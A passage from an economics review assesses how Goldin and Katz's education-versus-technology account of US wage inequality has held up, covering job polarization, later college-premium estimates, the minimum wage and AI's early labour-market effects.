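They doubt that the minimum wage explains much more, partly because its statistical relationship with inequality is implausibly strong. Between 1973 and 2005, a real minimum wage 1 log point higher was associated with a 50-10 gap 0.26 log points smaller and a 90-50 gap 0.48 log points smaller. The minimum wage can hardly have had its larger effect on people earning more than the median. Something else was probably driving both the minimum wage and inequality, and Autor and colleagues suggest that the labor market conditions that widened inequality may also have influenced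 Congress's decisions about the minimum.

The Brookings paper's main alternative explanation for the upper half of the wage distribution is performance pay, such as annual bonuses. Goldin and Katz cite work by Thomas Lemieux, Bentley MacLeod and Daniel Parent, who found that performance pay became more common and contributed to growing inequality in the top fifth of the distribution. It could be a competing cause, because bonuses could widen pay differences among graduates even if their productivity had not changed. But it could also be the way technology affected pay, if employers introduced bonuses because technology had made some workers much more productive than others. Goldin and Katz say the two explanations are hard to separate.

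### Did job polarization drive wages?

Mishel and colleagues take no strong view on whether jobs polarized, but argue that any polarization explains little about wages. Their critique also circulated as a working paper titled *Don't Blame the Robots*.

Mishel and colleagues' first argument is about timing. Middle-wage occupations, mostly in manufacturing and office work, had been shrinking since at least 1950, long before wage inequality began to rise. Their decline continued smoothly after 1979, so it does not explain well why the 50-10 gap first rose sharply and then fell. The long decline also conflicts with Goldin and Katz's view that the 1990s broke a pattern, going back to at least 1940, in which demand grew more for more skilled occupations. The disagreement may arise partly because Mishel and colleagues rank occupations by pay, while Goldin and Katz rank them by schooling.

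The timing of job polarization also depends on the data used. In the census data that Goldin and Katz use, low-skill jobs shrank as a share of employment in the 1980s. Using the Current Population Survey, Mishel and colleagues found that jobs polarized almost as much in the 1980s as in the 1990s. In the 2000s, they found that low-wage occupations grew as a share of employment, while middle- and high-wage occupations did not. In the survey data, low-wage occupations therefore expanded in all three decades, but relative pay at the bottom rose only in the 1990s.

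If their figures for the 1980s are right, they also weaken one argument against the lower minimum wage as an explanation for falling pay at the bottom. Autor and colleagues had reasoned that a lower minimum wage should lead employers to hire more low-wage workers, whereas the census recorded a sharp fall in low-skill employment. Growing employment and falling pay at the bottom would fit a lower minimum wage quite well.

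Mishel and colleagues then tested each step in the proposed explanation. They found little or no connection between an occupation's employment growth and its wage growth over a decade, or between changes in occupational wages and changes in the overall wage distribution. A large and growing share of the increase in inequality came from pay differences within detailed occupations. They also found that the U-shaped curves commonly used as evidence of job polarization fit the underlying data poorly. Lefter and Sand (2011) had reported similar results from census data in *Job Polarization in the U.S.*

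Timing is also a problem for Autor and Dorn's emphasis on low-wage service jobs. Excluding public safety, these jobs made up less than 13 percent of employment in 2007, only 2.1 percentage points more than in 1979. Nearly all of their wage growth between 1980 and 2005 came in the late 1990s, when their share of employment was flat. Most of their employment growth came in the 2000s, when their wages were falling.

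A defender of the task framework could reply that computers also change the work people do within an occupation. A secretary who stops typing letters and starts organizing projects is still counted as a secretary. That could reconcile the theory with growing inequality inside occupations, but it would also make counts of jobs by occupation much weaker evidence for it. The case that computers caused wage polarization is therefore strongest for the 1990s, when jobs and wages both grew fastest at the two ends, and considerably weaker for the decades on either side.

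## How the explanation has held up since 2005

The data in the 2007 paper end in 2005. The supply of graduates kept growing slowly over the next two decades, which in Goldin and Katz's model should have kept raising the college premium. Instead, the premium rose little after 2000 and stopped rising around 2015.

### The same calculations with later data

Goldin and Katz reran their calculations with David Autor in 2020, using wages through 2017. They first repeated the simulation that gives one year's workers another year's returns to schooling. The variance of log hourly wages rose by 0.065 between 1980 and 2000, and higher returns to schooling accounted for 75 percent of the increase. Between 2000 and 2017 the variance rose by nearly as much, 0.058, but returns to schooling accounted for only 38 percent. The share of growth in the 90-10 gap due to returns to schooling fell less, from 65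 to 48 percent.

Most of the rise in wage variance after 2000 came from growing pay differences among people with the same level of education, mainly college graduates. Inequality hardly changed among workers without a degree. The return to a year of postgraduate study rose from 13.1 to 17.6 log points between 2000 and 2017, while the return to a year of college rose only from 12.6 to 14.1.

Autor and colleagues then recalculated supply and demand. The table gives their estimates in log points per year, with an elasticity of 1.62.

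| Period | College premium | Relative supply | Relative demand |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1959–79 | 0.07 | 3.51 | 3.63 |
| 1979–99 | 1.19 | 2.28 | 4.21 |
| 1999–2017 | 0.20 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

If demand had kept growing at 4.21 percent a year after 1999, the premium would have risen by (4.21 − 1.96)/1.62, or about 1.4 log points a year. Over 18 years it would have risen by 25 log points, but it actually rose by less than 4. The model can fit this only if demand growth fell by almost half. Demand growth fell whatever the elasticity, which affects only the size of the fall, because supply and the premium both grew more slowly after 1999. Autor and colleagues call the slowdown puzzling because it came during decades of rapid progress in computers and robots. They suggest that a model with only two kinds of labor may leave out much of what those technologies did.

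The new figures also weaken the 2007 conclusion that demand growth did not speed up after 1980. With the years divided at 1979 and 1999, demand growth rises from 3.63 to 4.21 percent a year, which explains about a third of the premium's acceleration. Slower supply growth explains the rest.

*Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* (Katz 2025), written for the Jackson Hole symposium, extends the series to 2023. Returns to schooling explain 33 percent of the rise in inequality from 2000 to 2023, and the model predicts a higher college premium in the 2020s than workers received. This is the model's second failure, since it overpredicts even though the 2007 regression already allowed demand growth to slow after 1992. In his slides for the symposium, Katz lists remote work, AI, tight labor markets and inflation as possible reasons for the latest gap. Remote work could lower the premium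 if graduates accept less pay to work from home. About 40 percent of college workers still worked remotely, compared with fewer than 10 percent of high school workers.

### Slower demand and easier substitution

In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) kept the race model but let its parameters change over time. They divided workers aged 25 to 64 into 16 groups by age and sex, and estimated how each group's premium responded to the supply of graduates from 1961 to 2023.

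They estimate that from 1961 to 1996, growing demand added about 2.0 log points a year to the college wage premium, and the elasticity of substitution was about 2.5. For 1997 to 2023, they estimate that demand added only 0.5 log points a year and the elasticity was about 6.0. A model fitted only to the earlier period overpredicts the 2023 premium by about 25 log points.

McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, suggests that substitution became easier partly because familiarity with computers, once concentrated among graduates, has spread to almost everyone. McKay also reports that the ratio of online job postings that required a degree to those that did not fell from 1.2 in 2010 to 0.6 by 2020.

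Easier substitution weakens the downward pressure that a growing supply of graduates puts on the premium, so it would not lower the premium by itself. With an elasticity of 6, supply growth of 2 percent a year lowers the premium by only about 0.3 log points a year. This offsets most of the 0.5 log points that demand was adding, so the premium was almost flat. With substitution this easy, slow growth in schooling, the main cause in Goldin and Katz's account, can no longer do much to raise the premium.

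The slowdown in demand is better established than the new elasticity. The standard error on the later estimate is so large that the elasticity could be anywhere from about 3 to 35. When Bengali and colleagues drop the breakdown by age and sex, they can't distinguish the effect of supply after 1996 from zero. In their preferred model, the effect changes sign by the end of the period, which would mean that more graduates raise the premium, but they put little weight on that result.

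### What the elasticity implies about productivity

The elasticity of substitution, σ, also determines how much graduates' relative productivity, a/b, must have grown to explain the rise in relative demand for them. If α, skilled workers' share of work activities, stays fixed in Goldin and Katz's equation, a/b must have grown at the rate of demand growth divided by (σ − 1).

For 1980 to 2005, an elasticity of 1.64 gives implied demand growth of 3.76 percent a year. Dividing that by 0.64 gives growth in graduates' relative productivity of about 5.9 percent a year. An elasticity of 2.5 raises implied demand growth to 4.52 percent, but the divisor rises to 1.5, so relative productivity grows by only 3.0 percent a year. Over 25 years, graduates' productivity relative to other workers rises by a factor of 4.3 in the first case and 2.1 in the second.

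Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak use this sensitivity to argue for a high elasticity in the Cleveland Fed's *Demand for College Labor in the 21st Century* (2025). They compare workers with and without degrees from 1963 to 2022. An elasticity of 1.5 would require the relative efficiency of graduates to have grown 48-fold. Output would then have reached about six times its actual level, unless the efficiency of workers without degrees had fallen by 85 percent. Cline and Kaymak find this implausible and prefer an elasticity of 5, which implies that relative efficiency only doubled and stopped growing around 2000. Technology since then may therefore have favored neither group.

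Their objection to a low elasticity is weaker than it looks, because it treats the whole shift in demand as a change in how productive each group is. Technology can also move work from other workers to graduates, which raises α, the graduates' share of work activities in Goldin and Katz's equation. With an elasticity of 1.5, a rise in α from about 34 to 65 percent reproduces both the 48-fold increase and the 85 percent fall, even if nobody becomes better or worse at any task. It is much easier to believe that this share roughly doubled than that other workers lost most of their productivity.

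The finding that technology became neutral also depends on the high elasticity. With Autor and colleagues' figures for 1999 to 2017, an elasticity of 5 implies that graduates' relative productivity grew by 0.7 percent a year, and an elasticity of 1.62 implies 3.7 percent. Both rates are well below those for 1979 to 1999, which are 2.1 and 6.8 percent. Cline and Kaymak themselves caution that technology may have kept favoring graduates while graduates' average skills fell relative to other workers'.

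### The pace of new technology

Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2025), in *New Technologies and the College Premium*, explain why growth in demand for graduates might speed up and then slow down. In their model, graduates learn to use new technologies faster than other workers, but lose this advantage as the technologies become standard. A burst of invention therefore raises the college premium for decades, after which the premium falls.

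Hassan and colleagues tested the idea by tracing technologies through the text of patents and job postings. When a technology is new, 56 percent of the jobs that involve it require a degree, compared with 35 percent when it is 80 years old. The creation of new technologies sped up in the 1970s and slowed in the 2000s. When the researchers put this history into their model, the college wage premium rose by 27 log points, compared with an actual rise of 28, and then flattened.

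The close match overstates how much the theory explains, because this simulation holds the supply of graduates fixed. By their own estimate, the growing supply alone would have cut the premium by 80 log points. Once they include it, demand must have risen by 105 log points since 1980, and the pace of invention accounts for only about 25 of them. The other 80 are an unexplained residual, much like D in the Brookings paper. The theory is still useful for the stall, since it predicts a slowdown from something other than wages.

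### The minimum wage

Equitable Growth's *A college degree is not the solution to U.S. wage inequality* (2020) argues, like earlier critics, that the race model neglects unions, the minimum wage and employers' power to set pay. The article does not estimate how much these forces contributed to wage inequality.

*The Race Between Education, Technology, and the Minimum Wage* (Vogel 2023) made such an estimate by adding the inflation-adjusted minimum wage to the standard equation. Without it, the estimated amount that demand adds to the premium each year drops from 2.4 log points in data for 1963 to 1987 to 1.8 when the data run to 2017. With it, the estimate barely changes, from 2.2 to 2.1. On this account, growth in demand for graduates hardly slowed, but the falling minimum wage added to the premium's growth in the 1980s and its later recovery held the premium down.

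Few people earn the minimum wage, so it is surprising that it could matter so much. Vogel argues that many workers start at the minimum and move up by changing employers, using their current wage to bargain for the next one. A higher minimum therefore also raises the wages they bargain for later. Evidence from individual states fits this explanation. In the first year, a change in the minimum affects the premium about as much as its direct effect on minimum-wage workers would suggest, but over longer periods the effect is about three times as large.

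Vogel's estimates also help account for the jump in the premium in the 1980s, which supply growth alone could not explain. By these estimates, the 27 percent fall in the real minimum wage between 1979 and 1989 caused about a third of the premium's rise, and slower supply growth caused about half.

The national result is somewhat fragile. Autor, Katz and Kearney had found that the minimum wage could not explain the slowdown in demand, and Vogel gets the same weak result with their data and preferred time trend, though not with most other trends. The published version, Vogel (2025), concludes that minimum wages "play a role" in the premium's history, whereas the working paper's abstract had called that role central. The state evidence makes it hard to dismiss the minimum wage, but the national data end in 2017, so they cannot be used to explain why the model fails in the 2020s.

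### Wages in the lower half

Goldin and Katz's observation that inequality had stopped growing in the lower half of the distribution has held up well. Inequality among workers without degrees has been flat, and the return to a year of school up to twelfth grade fell from 7.5 log points in 2000 to 6.2 in 2017. That decline narrowed the wage gap between high school graduates and people who left after tenth grade by 2.6 log points. Katz reports that overall wage inequality has narrowed modestly since about 2015.

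The pandemic appears to have sped up this narrowing. David Autor, Arindrajit Dube and Annie McGrew found in 2023 that wages grew faster for less educated workers during the pandemic and the early recovery, and they linked this to stronger competition among employers for low-wage workers. That explanation differs from the task-based one in the Brookings paper, because a shortage of workers can raise low wages quickly without any change in technology. The gains may not last once hiring slows.

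Bengali and colleagues, however, found that the gap between college and high school pay widened slightly after the pandemic. They used weekly earnings, while Autor, Dube and McGrew used hourly wages, which can move differently from weekly earnings when people's hours change.

The newest figures show a clear fall in the college premium. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026), a paper featured on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, estimates that college graduates earned about 87 percent more than high school graduates in 2022 and 78 percent more in 2026 (log premiums of 0.626 and 0.575). In the standard model, this decline reflects the first sustained fall in relative demand for graduates since the series began in 1914, although Goldin and Katz's own figures imply that demand also fell in the 1940s.

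### From routine tasks to AI

Katz argues that AI could change work in a different way from the computers described in the Brookings paper. Classical computing needs explicit instructions, which largely confined it to routine work. AI systems learn from examples, so they can do tasks that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, such as writing emails, analyzing data or preparing presentations. If AI takes over the abstract work that graduates do, technological progress could reduce demand for graduates.

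The effect on pay also depends on which parts of a job AI takes over. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, start with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, who both did mostly routine work 40 years ago but whose fortunes then diverged. In Katz's summary of their research, the effect of automation depends on whether it raises or lowers the expertise an occupation needs. If AI removes an accountant's simplest tasks, fewer people can do the harder work that remains, which tends to raise pay. If it removes the hardest tasks, more people can compete for the job and pay tends to fall.

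The early studies of generative AI that Katz cites found large effects on productivity but small ones on the labor market. Generative AI made writers, customer support workers and software developers more productive, with the biggest gains for novices and less skilled workers. But a study of Denmark by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found little effect on wages or hours, and an American study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag found no effect on employment or unemployment. Andrew Johnston and Christos Makridis, however, found modest gains in wages and employment in sectors where AI mainly assists workers, and losses where it mainly replaces them.

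By 2026 the evidence that AI was affecting wages was stronger. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* found that wage growth after 2022 slowed most in the occupations most exposed to AI, which employ a disproportionate share of graduates. This fits Katz's concern, but faster raises for less educated workers could produce a similar pattern. AI also can't explain the earlier stall, which began long before these tools existed. Young graduates are still less likely to be unemployed than other young workers, but the gap is the smallest since the late 1970s. All4Ed (2026), an education advocacy group, cites research by Cline and Kaymak that traces this to a decades-long decline in how quickly graduates find jobs. Overall unemployment was still about 4.1 percent in September 2026, according to Boles (2026), in *Why AI hasn't triggered mass layoffs — yet*. The economist Doug Elmendorf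 told Boles that AI's effects on the labor market so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects five to fifteen years from now.
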